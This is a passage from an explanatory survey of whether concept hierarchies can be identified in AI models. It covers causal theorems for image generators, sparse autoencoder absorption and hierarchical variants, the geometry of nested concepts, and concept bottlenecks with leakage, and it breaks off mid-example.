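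The paper argues that this is how "bicycle" relates to wheels, frame and handlebars. In the usual top-down model, the parts are independent given that the object is a bicycle, so the model could generate a frame that does not reach the wheels. Adding links between the parts can prevent this, but it crowds the graph. A selection model needs only an arrow from each part to the whole. It still generates from top to bottom, picking the whole first and then a compatible set of parts.

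Several graphs may still fit the data, and the paper chooses between them by causal minimality, the principle that the true causal model is the simplest one that explains the data. Here, "simplest" means having few links. The central condition, sparse connectivity, says that for each part $\tilde Z$ there must be some set of wholes $\mathbf Z$ that have only that part in common:

$$\bigcap_{Z\in\mathbf Z}\mathrm{Pa}(Z)=\{\tilde Z\}$$

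$\mathrm{Pa}(Z)$ stands for the parts of $Z$, which are its "parents" because the arrows start from them. For example:

| Whole | Parts |
|---|---|
| Bicycle | wheel, handlebars, bicycle frame |
| Car | wheel, door |
| Jet ski | handlebars, hull |

Bicycles share only wheels with cars and only handlebars with jet skis, so both parts meet the condition. The bicycle frame does not, because it occurs only in bicycles, where it always comes with wheels and handlebars. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a model will learn the frame as a separate concept.

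The paper gives a similar example. If "knight" and "horse" always occur together in the data, a model will learn them as one fused concept. To separate them, the model needs pictures in which one appears without the other. So even under the theory's assumptions, the concepts depend on the collection of images as well as on the objects in them.

The proof works down the hierarchy one level at a time:

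1. It starts with the images' captions. Changing one word changes the distribution of some visual concepts and leaves the others alone, which identifies the group of concepts connected to that word.
2. It counts how many concepts are connected to several words together, and uses the totals to find the overlaps. If "bicycle" affects three concepts, "car" affects two, and the two words together affect four, then they share $3+2-4=1$ concept.
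3. It intersects the groups until each concept stands alone, which is where sparse connectivity is necessary.
4. It uses the concepts it has found in place of the captions and repeats the procedure one level down.

To separate $n$ parts, a whole must have at least $n+1$ values that affect the parts in sufficiently different ways. A caption that records only whether a bicycle is present has two values, which is enough for only one part. For the three parts in the table, the captions would have to distinguish at least four cases, such as different kinds of bicycle. In practice, an error near the top would also affect every level below it.

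### Concept graphs from two image generators

Kong and colleagues then extracted concept graphs from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) at three noise levels: step 899 (nearly all noise), step 500, and step 100 (a nearly finished image). Each SAE had a dictionary of 5,120 features and kept the 10 strongest. For 10,000 captions, the team recorded which features were among the strongest, then ran PC, a causal discovery algorithm, on these yes-or-no records. PC starts with a link between every pair of features and removes the link between any two that are independent once some of the others are known. It then works out the direction of some of the remaining links.

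In one graph, a feature at step 899 covered a cat's whole face. Features at step 500 covered regions such as the centre or the upper part of the face, and features at step 100 covered the eyes and mouth. Strengthening the whole-face feature changed the entire face, while strengthening the upper-face feature changed only that area.

The team also measured, over many images, how much of the image the strongest feature at each step covered and how much the result changed when they switched that feature off. They measured the change with a perceptual distance, which compares images through a neural network's activity and is meant to approximate how different they look to people.

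| Step | Share of image covered | Perceptual distance after switching off |
|---|---|---|
| 899 | 0.53 | 0.220 |
| 500 | 0.30 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.002 |

Features at the noisiest step clearly have wider effects. The evidence for three distinct levels is weaker, since the strongest features at steps 500 and 100 affect almost the same area. The perceptual distances differ by a factor of ten, but a change at step 500 also has more of the generation process left to spread through. A fairer test would compare each feature with a random change of the same size at the same step.

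To test the role of sparsity, the team varied the number of features that the SAE at step 500 could keep, and generated 100 images of pandas:

| Features kept | Overlap between features | Share of image covered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.108 | 26% |
| 10 | 0.089 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.235 | 37% |

Keeping 10 features gave the least overlap and the best coverage. With 100, the graph contained many irrelevant links, and with 4 it left out much of the panda. But results varied widely between images, with standard deviations of 12 to 17 percentage points for coverage. A tidy division of the picture also scores well on these measures whether or not it matches the true latent variables.

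A second difficulty is that the theorem limits how many parts each concept is linked to, while an SAE limits how many features are active at once, so ten active features could each have hundreds of links to the level below. The paper describes the SAE as an approximation of the theorem's condition. The theorem is also about continuous variables, but the PC algorithm received only yes-or-no records. PC's usual guarantees also assume that no unrecorded cause influences several features, and a prompt could easily be such a cause.

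The graph was still useful for editing. To make a new drink without ice, the team strengthened a high-level feature for the cup and suppressed a mid-level feature for the ice cubes. They could also change a dog separately from the crown it was wearing. According to the paper, conventional methods struggled with these combinations and could turn the drink into a person. On three simpler edits, the hierarchical method preserved more of the original image than an SAE without levels. Its similarity scores were 0.93 versus 0.83 for adding a tabby pattern to a cat, 0.91 versus 0.83 for adding mountains, and 0.96 versus 0.95 for replacing a rock with a tree stump.

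The team also suppressed features for nudity. On one set of prompts designed to elicit it, a detector found nudity in 98.7% of the original model's images and 0.66% after the edit. The team says its method was the best on every benchmark, but its results show other methods slightly ahead on two of the four. Another method reached 1.99% on the same prompts. Tinaz and colleagues describe it as editing SAE features in the part of the model that processes the prompt. Good control therefore does not require a hierarchy over noise levels.

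Flux.1-Schnell, a newer image generator with 12 billion parameters, needs only four steps, so the team trained one SAE for each step. Suppressing one feature during the last three steps reduced the nudity rate on those prompts from 27% to 3%. This result shows that the features are useful in a different kind of network, but it is weaker evidence for the hierarchy than the multi-level edits.

### Is noise level a level of abstraction?

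Both papers treat the noise level as a level in the concept hierarchy, as *Learning by Analogy* does with its peacock and beak.

The 2024 paper tested this by adding words to the prompt partway through generation. Adding "dog" worked only from the first step, while adding "wide eyes" still worked from step 5, so the team concluded that "dog" is the higher-level concept. When they changed "dog" to "big dog", the eyes changed but a tree's branches did not, so they drew a link from "dog" to "eyes" and none to "branch".

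By the same test, "sketch" is a higher-level concept than "wide eyes", because the style also has to enter early. But wide eyes are neither a kind of sketch nor a part of one. The test orders concepts from coarse to fine, because it measures how early each one has to enter, which often depends on how much of the image it affects. The cat graph looks like a hierarchy of parts only because eyes take up less space than a face. The method has no comparable way to find a hierarchy of kinds, since "animal" is more general than "cat" but covers the same pixels.

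The order also depends on the type of noise. *Generative Modelling With Inverse Heat Dissipation* (2022) explains that coarse patterns in natural images are much stronger than fine ones, so ordinary noise hides the fine detail first. *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models* (2025) introduces a process that hides coarse and fine patterns at the same rate, and another that hides the coarse ones first, so that generation runs from fine to coarse. In models trained this way, the noise level would not sort concepts as it does in Stable Diffusion, even with the same images and true latent variables.

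Even in an ordinary diffusion model, later features are not always simpler. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) sorts features by when they are most active. An early one responded to images with a woman as the main subject. A late one responded to necklaces on display busts, which is a whole object in a particular setting rather than a texture or an edge. It may be an exception, since it was the only one of the eight late features examined whose top images all showed the same object.

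### Do the guarantees apply to a trained model?

Nobody can check the conditions on real photographs, because the true latent variables are unknown. Kong and colleagues accept this and offer as indirect support that they found a meaningful hierarchy when they enforced sparsity. This support is weak, because forcing a graph to be sparse makes it easier to read even if the true graph is dense.

A laboratory experiment suggests that such assumptions can fail even in very simple systems. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, photographed a light source through two rotating polarising filters. Five settings produced each image: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. An ordinary network trained with the correct answers could recover all five from the images, so the images contained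 the necessary information. The team also tested three methods designed to recover such causes without the answers, and none did so consistently.

One of the methods received 60,000 images. The variables it recovered had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true settings on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones, and it produced very different graphs from different random starting points. Gamella and colleagues attribute the drop to small random fluctuations in the light and the camera, which the method's theory leaves out. They did not test the methods of Kong's groups, which allow for some independent noise, so the result does not refute those methods. It is still a warning, especially since photographs from the web are much messier than images made with one lamp and two filters.

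Researchers can identify more when they control how the data arise or when the data form a sequence, but a collection of unrelated photographs offers neither advantage. *Unsupervised learning of physical concepts via causal representation learning* (2026) proves that one can recover the variables of a physical system, up to order, shift and scale, from data divided into suitable environments, and argues that standard experimental designs meet its conditions. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* (2025) shows that $2L+1$ consecutive observations (seven for three layers) can identify a hierarchy with $L$ layers as a whole and, under further conditions, its individual variables.

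The theorems also assume that the learned model gives exactly the true distribution. A trained network only comes close, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) shows that this may not be enough for a family of models that includes classifiers and autoregressive language models. With enough variety in the data, two models in this family that give exactly the same probabilities must have the same internal representation, up to an invertible linear transformation. But two models that give almost the same probabilities can still have very different representations.

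Their construction starts with a model whose inputs form clusters, one for each answer, and rearranges the clusters to make a second model. As both models become more confident, the difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero, but the clusters stay in different places. The team saw a similar effect in real classifiers trained on small images. They also defined a stricter measure of distance that guarantees similar representations when two models are close, and wider networks came closer by this measure in artificial experiments. So the problem may be less severe in large networks, but a low training error alone does not rule it out. Nielsen and colleagues did not study diffusion models, and the 2024 paper says its theory "does not directly translate to guarantees" for them.

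### Which way do the arrows point?

The 2024 and 2025 papers give opposite causal accounts of the same kind of image. In one, a dog's breed causes its eyes and nose, which are independent once we know the breed. In the other, a cat's eyes and mouth cause its face, and they depend on each other once we know the face. *Learning by Analogy*, which appeared in the same month as *Beyond the Black Box* and shares several authors with it, returns to top-down causes and proves its own identifiability theorem for continuous concepts.

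The theorems do not contradict each other. Each shows that only one hierarchy of a certain type can fit the data, but neither shows that the data came from a hierarchy of that type. Good results in practice do not show this either. *Learning by Analogy* used its top-down theory to adapt Stable Diffusion 1.5, and the adapted model scored 79.3 on a test of complex prompts, compared with 74.9 for the best earlier method in its main comparison.

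*Beyond the Black Box* replies that minimality favours the selection model. Suppose a bicycle has five parts, and each must fit all the others. A top-down graph needs five arrows from the bicycle to its parts and up to ten links between the parts, while a selection graph needs only five arrows. *Learning by Analogy* partly concedes this by listing the absence of links within a level as a limitation.

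But it also suggests the remedy of adding another level. If a hidden "size" variable made the five parts fit, a top-down graph would need only ten arrows. If we merged size into the bicycle variable, giving it states such as "small bicycle" and "large bicycle", we would be back to five. Counting arrows therefore settles the question only if we first agree on the variables, and merging variables was the original problem. The count also ignores how complicated each relation is. The selection model's five arrows stand for a function that must determine whether a whole arrangement of parts makes a bicycle, and that function may be as hard to understand as the network itself.

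A later paper, *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), weakens the causal claim. Kong, Liu and colleagues extend the selection model to language models' written reasoning, where the hidden variables are reusable skills and ways of passing on intermediate results. They describe the arrows as "drawn in the identification direction", and each higher variable as a summary of the ones below it. On this reading, an upward arrow means that we can work out the whole from its parts, as we can with a bicycle, whatever caused it. As with the knight and the horse, if a model's training examples always show a skill in the same context, the examples alone may not be enough to separate the skill from the context. They argue that reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and gets rewards for correct ones, can provide the missing variety.

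### True variables and human concepts

Even if all the conditions held and a model recovered the true latent variables exactly, a variable could be a combination of proportions that no cyclist has a name for. Kong and colleagues say that describing a concept in words is a separate step that needs human validation.

Relabelling also leaves out similarities between states, which people care about. If a variable has a state for each breed of dog, the theorem allows any renumbering of those states, so it does not imply that a poodle is more like a spaniel than like a husky. Such similarities would have to come from elsewhere in the hierarchy.

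The 2025 proof starts from captions that people wrote, so some agreement with human concepts is built in. Captions that distinguish road bikes from track bikes, for example, give the method a way to separate the visual concepts that differ between them. But if every knight in the image collection rides a horse, the method may correctly identify a single "mounted knight" variable, even though people have separate words for knights and horses. Someone who wanted to remove only the horse would then have no feature to switch off.

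## Can a hierarchy be read out of a trained model's activity?

Many hierarchies may fit the same data, but we can look in a trained model's internal activity for the concepts it uses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns that activity into a flat list of features, which one could then try to sort into layers. This is hard because when concepts are nested, as "apple" is nested in "fruit", the general ones tend to disappear from the list or become unreliable.

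### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, a small SAE dictionary might have one feature for punctuation marks, while a larger one might have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks but no general feature. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists but fails to activate on some of the examples it should cover.

Suppose that whenever a model reads the name of a fruit, its activity contains a direction $f$, and that for "apple" it also contains a second direction $a$. Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. For simplicity, we ignore whatever distinguishes the other fruits. Two different dictionaries can then reconstruct the activity perfectly:

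| | "Fruit" feature is active on | Direction of "apple" feature | Active features on "apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | all fruit | $a$ | 2 |
| Absorbed | all fruit except apples | $f+a$ | 1 |

If 1% of words are apples and 4% are other fruit, the separate dictionary uses an average of 0.06 active features per word and the absorbed one uses 0.05. Neither makes any reconstruction error, so the sparsity penalty favours the absorbed dictionary, in which the fruit feature is inactive on apples.

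Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, proved a more general version. They let the apple feature take over a fraction $\delta$ of the fruit direction, and penalised the total strength of the active features. The penalty is then proportional to

$$p_{\text{apple}}(2-\delta)+p_{\text{other fruit}}$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Training therefore gains from every small step towards full absorption. If the dictionary also had room for a pear feature, a banana feature and so on, each could take over $f$ in the same way. The fruit feature would then never be active, and absorption would have become splitting.

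Chanin and colleagues found absorption in real SAEs by testing whether features tracked the first letters of words. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model from Google, one feature seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short", where a feature specific to "short" activated instead. Switching off that specific feature affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other. The effect vanished when the researchers first removed the part of the feature's direction that represented starting with S. The model was therefore still using the fact that "short" starts with S, but the SAE had put that fact in the feature for "short" instead of the one for "starts with S".

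Every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, had some absorption, and larger or sparser SAEs had more. So if a "dog" feature doesn't activate on a picture of a poodle, we can't conclude that the model fails to represent poodles as dogs, because the SAE may be at fault.

Absorption may also help reveal the hierarchy it damages. In the example, the absorbed apple feature responds only to $a$ but adds $f+a$ to the reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues suggest searching for such mismatches to find which features are parents of which, though they warn that a mismatch can have other causes.

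### When does one parent feature replace its children?

An SAE can also fail in the opposite direction, by keeping "fruit" and dropping "apple", "pear" and "banana". Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out in *HiPACE* when this gives a lower training loss. They call this absorption too, but their appendix separates it from the gaps that Chanin's team studied, so "parent-only coding" is a clearer name.

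In their model, each child $i$ has the direction $v+\alpha r_i$. The parent direction $v$ is common to the whole family, $r_i$ is specific to one child, and $\alpha$ is the size of the specific part. All of the directions $v, r_1, r_2,\dots$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If $k$ children are active at once, the activity is

$$x=kv+\alpha\sum_{i\ \text{active}} r_i$$

With a price of $\lambda$ for each active feature, there are two simple options:

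- *Code each child.* The SAE uses $k$ features and makes no error, for a cost of $\lambda k$.
- *Code only the parent.* It uses one feature and loses all the specific parts, for a cost of $\lambda+\alpha^2k$.

The costs are equal at

$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2k}{k-1}$$

and above this price, parent-only coding is cheaper. For three active children and $\alpha=0.5$, the boundary is $0.25\times 3/2=0.375$:

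| Price per feature, $\lambda$ | Cost of three child features | Cost of one parent feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| 0.375 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 |

When only one child is active, there is no boundary, because each option uses one feature and the parent alone makes an error. We can therefore learn little from the formula about a sentence that mentions a single apple.

It also makes a readable hierarchy harder to obtain, because the exact description with the lowest penalty leaves out the parent as long as the penalty treats every feature alike. The natural dictionary would contain "fruit" and, separately, whatever makes each fruit different. This dictionary needs four active features to describe three fruits exactly, so its penalty is always $\lambda$ higher than that of coding the children directly. The child features in this model all contain the direction $v$,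 so they are an example of splitting.

Zhang and colleagues first checked the formula on artificial data. They computed the loss of both options for each sample and found the switch within 6% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings, which mainly confirms the algebra. When they trained SAEs on such data, the SAEs switched roughly where predicted in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, which had the largest families, the dictionaries kept a parent alongside some children.

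They then turned to public SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small language model, and took families of words from WordNet, such as a kind of thing and its subkinds. For each family, they measured how much better the SAE's directions matched the family's shared direction than those of its individual members. Families with a lower boundary should have a larger gap in favour of the parent, which would give a negative correlation. These are the rank correlations after controlling for family size:

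| Families | Layer 6 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 used to develop the measure | −0.681 | −0.933 |
| Held-out families (75 and 41) | −0.605 | −0.914 |

The team fixed the whole procedure before scoring the held-out families. As a control, they replaced each family's true members with words from other families 500 times, and none of these regroupings gave as strong a correlation. The SAEs' directions therefore reflect something about real word families.

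However, this was the team's second attempt. Their preregistered test measured how often one feature was the strongest for all the members of a family. The theory required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the test gave +0.41, which the team attributes largely to a bias from family size. The replacement measure uses the average of the family's directions at layer 6 but their main axis of variation at layer 11, where the average did no better than random regroupings.

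The number of children active at once in real text is also unknown, so the team used the family's size in place of $k$. The predicted boundary then depends on both family size and $\alpha^2$, a measure of how much the members differ. In the failed test, family size dominated and $\alpha^2$ showed no detectable effect. The correlations in the table control for family size, so they mainly reflect $\alpha^2$. They support the plausible idea that SAEs give tight families a stronger shared direction, but they barely test the formula's dependence on $k$.

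Both arguments also assume that training finds the optimal dictionary. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features, some of which were active only when a parent was. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged a parent with its child, which the theory predicts the best solution would do. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but used 10 to 28 times too many active features, most of which pointed far from the true directions. Training for twice as long made no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it.

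The SAEs did just as badly when no features were nested, so nesting was not the cause. The data packed 256 features into 64 dimensions, with about eight active at once, and the SAEs were an older type, so newer designs might do better. The experiment still shows that SAEs can reconstruct data accurately without learning the correct features, a problem that arises before anyone tries to arrange the features in layers.

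### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed a simple remedy named after Russian nesting dolls. They order the features and train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the smaller ones. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 features had to reconstruct the activity alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to 65,536. The loss adds up the errors of all the dictionaries:

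$$\sum_{m}\lVert x-\hat x_m\rVert^2$$

where $\hat x_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features.

For example, suppose the smallest dictionary has room for "fruit" but not for "apple". Its reconstruction of an apple lacks only $a$ when "fruit" is active, for an error of 1, but lacks both $f$ and $a$ when "fruit" is inactive, for an error of 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss for every apple and saves one active feature, so it now lowers the total loss only if the sparsity penalty per active feature is above 1.

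On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active features per token, the difference was large:

| | Matryoshka SAE | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate in the first-letter test | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Features needed for each first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance in activity explained | 70% | 72% |

In a model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE's feature for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once "Lily" had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE had features for "Lily", "Sue" and female names in general, and the general feature still responded to "Lily" and "Sue". The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train.

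Zhang and colleagues calculate that if the smallest dictionary always contains the parent direction, coding a child's specific part is worthwhile only when $\lambda$ is below $\alpha^2$. In the earlier example, this lowers the threshold from 0.375 to 0.25, so the children would disappear at a smaller $\lambda$.

A Matryoshka SAE has levels but no links between them. It places "female names" before "Lily", but someone still has to work out that the two belong together. The order also depends on how much each feature helps reconstruction, so a specific concept that is very common in the training text could come before a general but rare one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that retraining or changing the sparsity may not produce the same features.

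### SAEs with explicit parents and children

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the links into the SAE. Their design has two levels:

1. A top-level SAE picks the 32 strongest general features, such as "dog".
2. Each general feature has its own small SAE with 16 or 64 child features, such as breeds. This small SAE runs only when its parent is active.
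3. The small SAE works in a space of just 4 or 8 dimensions and keeps only its strongest child.
4. The reconstruction is the sum of the active parents and their chosen children.

The training loss also includes the error from the parents alone, so a parent has to be useful by itself, not just as a switch for its children.

The team trained these SAEs on a billion samples of Gemma 2-2B's activity on Wikipedia text. The SAEs reconstructed the activity better than standard SAEs with the same number of top-level features, with less absorption and little extra computation. They were also more consistent across languages. When the team compared the eight strongest features for an English sentence with the eight strongest for its French translation, an average of 8.4 out of a possible 16 features appeared in only one of the two lists, compared with 9.8 for standard SAEs.

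Better reconstruction is weak evidence that the hierarchy is right, because the new design has many more features. The examples are more informative. One parent feature responds to marriage and has children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another stands for the San Francisco Bay Area and has a child for Stanford. A third stands for airports and has children for American airports, the size of airports, and the word "airport". The levels therefore mix kinds (American airports), parts (Stanford) and related topics (divorce). In all three cases the child is active only in the context of its parent, and the design cannot distinguish them.

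Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, showed that even a related topic is not guaranteed. Researchers had usually identified parents and children in an SAE by what the paper calls activation coverage:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{number of cases in which both are active}}{\text{number of cases in which the child is active}}$$

If the parent feature is active in close to 100% of the cases where the child is, the child is almost never active without the parent. A hierarchy of kinds requires this, since every apple is a fruit, but it is not sufficient. In a collection of outdoor photographs, a "sky" feature might be active whenever a "bicycle" feature is, even though a bicycle is not a kind of sky.

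The team found two versions of this problem in SAEs for GPT-2 small. One feature was active on about 20% of all tokens and had no clear meaning, yet by this measure it was the parent of most other features. Another feature responded mainly to expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Two of its apparent children were more specific time features, but a third responded to political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature was slightly active on those words, and the coverage formula counts slight activity the same as strong activity.

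Cao and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. They train a linear probe to detect the cases in which the child is active, and take the probe's direction $d^*$ as the child's true concept. With $d_c$ and $d_p$ for the directions of the child and parent features, the score is

$$\min(d^*\cdot d_c,\ d^*\cdot d_p)$$

This score is high only if both features point towards the child's concept. The two time features passed with "time" as their parent, but the political feature scored much lower.

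The Tree SAE assigns each feature either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent. A child can be active only when its parent is. As in a Matryoshka SAE, each layer must reduce the error left by the layers before it, which pushes parent and child to describe the same thing together. Some children are never active because they have the wrong parent, so training regularly moves them to parents that still leave a lot of error.

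The test covered 100 parent features from each SAE and required the directions of both parent and child to be among the five closest to the probe's direction. Tree SAEs had substantially more valid pairs than standard or Matryoshka SAEs. They avoided absorption about as well as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activity more accurately. One learned tree separated company names from a broader feature and then divided them further. However, many Tree SAE features were never active, and some parent-child pairs still failed the test.

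The new condition is an improvement, but it tests only for a shared direction. Marriage and divorce would probably pass, although neither is a kind of the other. The "true concept" also comes from the child feature's activity, so the probe will learn any gaps in that activity.

### The geometry of nested concepts

The two-level design follows the account in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) of how language models arrange such concepts. Earlier work had mostly studied opposites, such as male and female. According to the summary in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), a contrast of this kind has a direction, while a concept with no natural opposite, such as "animal", is a vector with both a direction and a definite length.

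The account has two main parts. First, making a concept more specific should not change the general part. Corgi is the sum of "dog" and "what makes a dog a corgi", and the second vector is perpendicular to the first:

$$(v_{\text{corgi}}-v_{\text{dog}})\cdot v_{\text{dog}}=0$$

Second, the members of a category are the corners of a simplex, a flat-sided shape (polytope) with one more corner than it has dimensions. Three breeds form a triangle, and four form a tetrahedron.

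If this is right, the model's activity already contains a hierarchy of kinds, and simple arithmetic is enough to read it out. But the LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) objected that similar patterns arise with random vectors in high dimensions.

A short calculation shows how. Give every word in a dictionary a random vector of length 1 in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Such vectors are almost perpendicular to one another. Now pick any 100 words and call them "animals", and pick any 20 of those and call them "dogs". Represent each category by the average of its words. The squared length of the animal vector is about 1/100. The product of the dog and animal vectors is also about 1/100, because each of the 20 dog words appears once among the 100 animal words. Therefore

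$$(v_{\text{dog}}-v_{\text{animal}})\cdot v_{\text{animal}}\approx \tfrac{1}{100}-\tfrac{1}{100}=0$$

The perpendicular pattern appears even though the vectors contain no information about animals. It follows from averaging over nested lists of words. The simplex is no more informative. Random vectors are all about the same distance apart, so any four form a nearly regular tetrahedron.

The required shapes also fit easily into the available space. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) proves that a hierarchy with $L$ levels and $b$ children per concept needs at least $L+b-1$ dimensions to meet both conditions. The paper calculates this minimum as $14+25-1=38$ for WordNet, while the image-and-text model it studies has 768 dimensions.

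The objection shows only that these two patterns are poor evidence for a hierarchy, and models may still have one. A better test would use words left out of the average. If the vectors were random, a new animal word would have almost no overlap with the animal vector. If the model represents animals as a category, the new word should overlap with that vector about as much as the original words did, and more than words for tools or cities do.

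The geometry can help to interpret a model's vectors when the hierarchy is already known. Nguyen and colleagues used it to explain how a classifier labels images. Their method follows a path such as animal, mammal, cat, and at each step adds the vector for what distinguishes the narrower concept. It identified the concepts in an image more accurately than methods that choose from a flat list. But people supplied the hierarchy or a separate method constructed it, so the result doesn't show that one could have discovered it from the vectors.

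Another reply is that the geometry may reflect real regularities in language. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes it to the words that tend to appear together in text. Similarly, networks trained on artificial grammars grouped symbols that had the same surroundings. This explanation does not establish that the model uses "animal" as a step in its computation, which one would have to test by changing the activity.

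Zhang and colleagues tried such a change in Pythia-160m. Adding a family's parent direction to the activity made the model slightly more likely to produce the name of the category, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random directions had almost no effect. But adding a child's direction raised the probability just as much as adding the parent's. The family as a whole has a direction that affects the model's output, but the experiment could not separate the parent level from the child level.

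### Is there a bottom layer?

A hierarchy of concepts seems to need basic concepts from which to build the rest. Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find these basic concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features. Most of these SAEs were for GPT-2 small.

In a first experiment, researchers moved features from larger sparse autoencoders (SAEs) into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. For example, a 1,536-feature SAE had a feature for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-feature SAE had nothing similar. Other features made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already covered the same information in a different form.

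Large dictionaries have a different problem, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with three colours and three shapes. Six features, one for each colour and shape, can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active at a time. The sparsity penalty is lower for the nine, so training favours them even though the six are more basic.

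To see whether this happens in practice, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the first. It had to describe each of 49,152 features as a sum of a few out of 2,304 more basic ones, using four on average. Some results were:

| Original feature | Some of its components |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, words starting with E |
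| Rugby | sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

A language model given only descriptions of the components picked the right original feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The components also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Some of the features in large SAEs are thus combinations of features that small SAEs had already found. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a set of features that is both complete and basic, and they recommend choosing the size that suits the task.

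The components explained only about 55% of the variation in the original directions, so part of the Einstein feature may be specific to Einstein rather than a combination of "famous", "German", "scientist" and "starts with E".

These components also change what "bottom" means. "Scientist" is a simpler component than "Einstein", but it is above "Einstein" in a hierarchy of kinds, just as "fruit" is above "apple". If we build concepts by adding directions, the most general concepts are the building blocks, so they are at the bottom of that hierarchy but at the top of the hierarchy of kinds. A diagram that puts "basic" features in its lowest row could therefore be read either way.

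An alternative is to use the model's own neurons as the bottom layer. Leask and colleagues give the usual objection, that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Two publications challenged that view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if their positive and negative activity are considered separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

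Neurons would have clear advantages as a starting point. Everyone who studies a model finds the same neurons, without having to choose a dictionary size or sparsity penalty. The connections between neurons are also part of the model, whereas an SAE only approximates the model's activity. Absorption would not arise at this level, because no second network would be rewriting the activity with as few features as possible.

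But even if each neuron has one main job, a concept can depend on many neurons. "Fruit" might depend on 50, each of which also helps with other concepts at other times. Someone would still have to find that group and decide where it ends, and a method that described it with as few parts as possible could reintroduce absorption at the level of groups. A neuron's job also may not be simple in human terms, since it could be as specific as recognising one phrase. Neurons may offer a fixed place to start, but the higher levels of the hierarchy would still depend on how researchers group them.

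## Can a concept hierarchy be built into the model?

If researchers make a model use named concepts from the start, they don't have to search for them afterwards. The usual design is a concept bottleneck, a layer of named concepts that the model's information must pass through. Koh and colleagues introduced it for classifiers in 2020.

Suppose we want to identify birds in photographs. A network $\phi$ turns a photograph $x$ into one number for each concept, such as "brown wings" or "webbed feet". A final step $\psi$ then predicts the species $y$ from those numbers alone:

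$$x \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } c \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ } y$$

The training photographs need labels for the concepts as well as the species, and training penalises errors in both. If $\psi$ is linear, each species' score is a weighted sum of the concept values, so we can see how much "webbed feet" contributed. If the model misses a bird's webbed feet, we can also intervene by setting that concept's value to 1, and the model then recomputes the species.

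The predicted species can depend on the photograph only through the listed numbers. But the explanation is true only if each number encodes the concept it is named after and nothing else.

### Concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when a unit encodes information beyond the concept it is named for. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from the AI company Guide Labs, gives the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender.

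A smaller example shows why training produces leakage. Suppose a bottleneck has a single unit, "wing colour", which should output 1 for brown wings and 0 for any other colour. The model has to tell house sparrows from wrens, but both have brown wings. A unit that meant only wing colour would output 1 for both, and the model could only guess the species. However, the unit can output any number between 0 and 1:

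| | Output for sparrows | Output for wrens | Concept loss | Species loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Leakage | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.06 | close to 0 |

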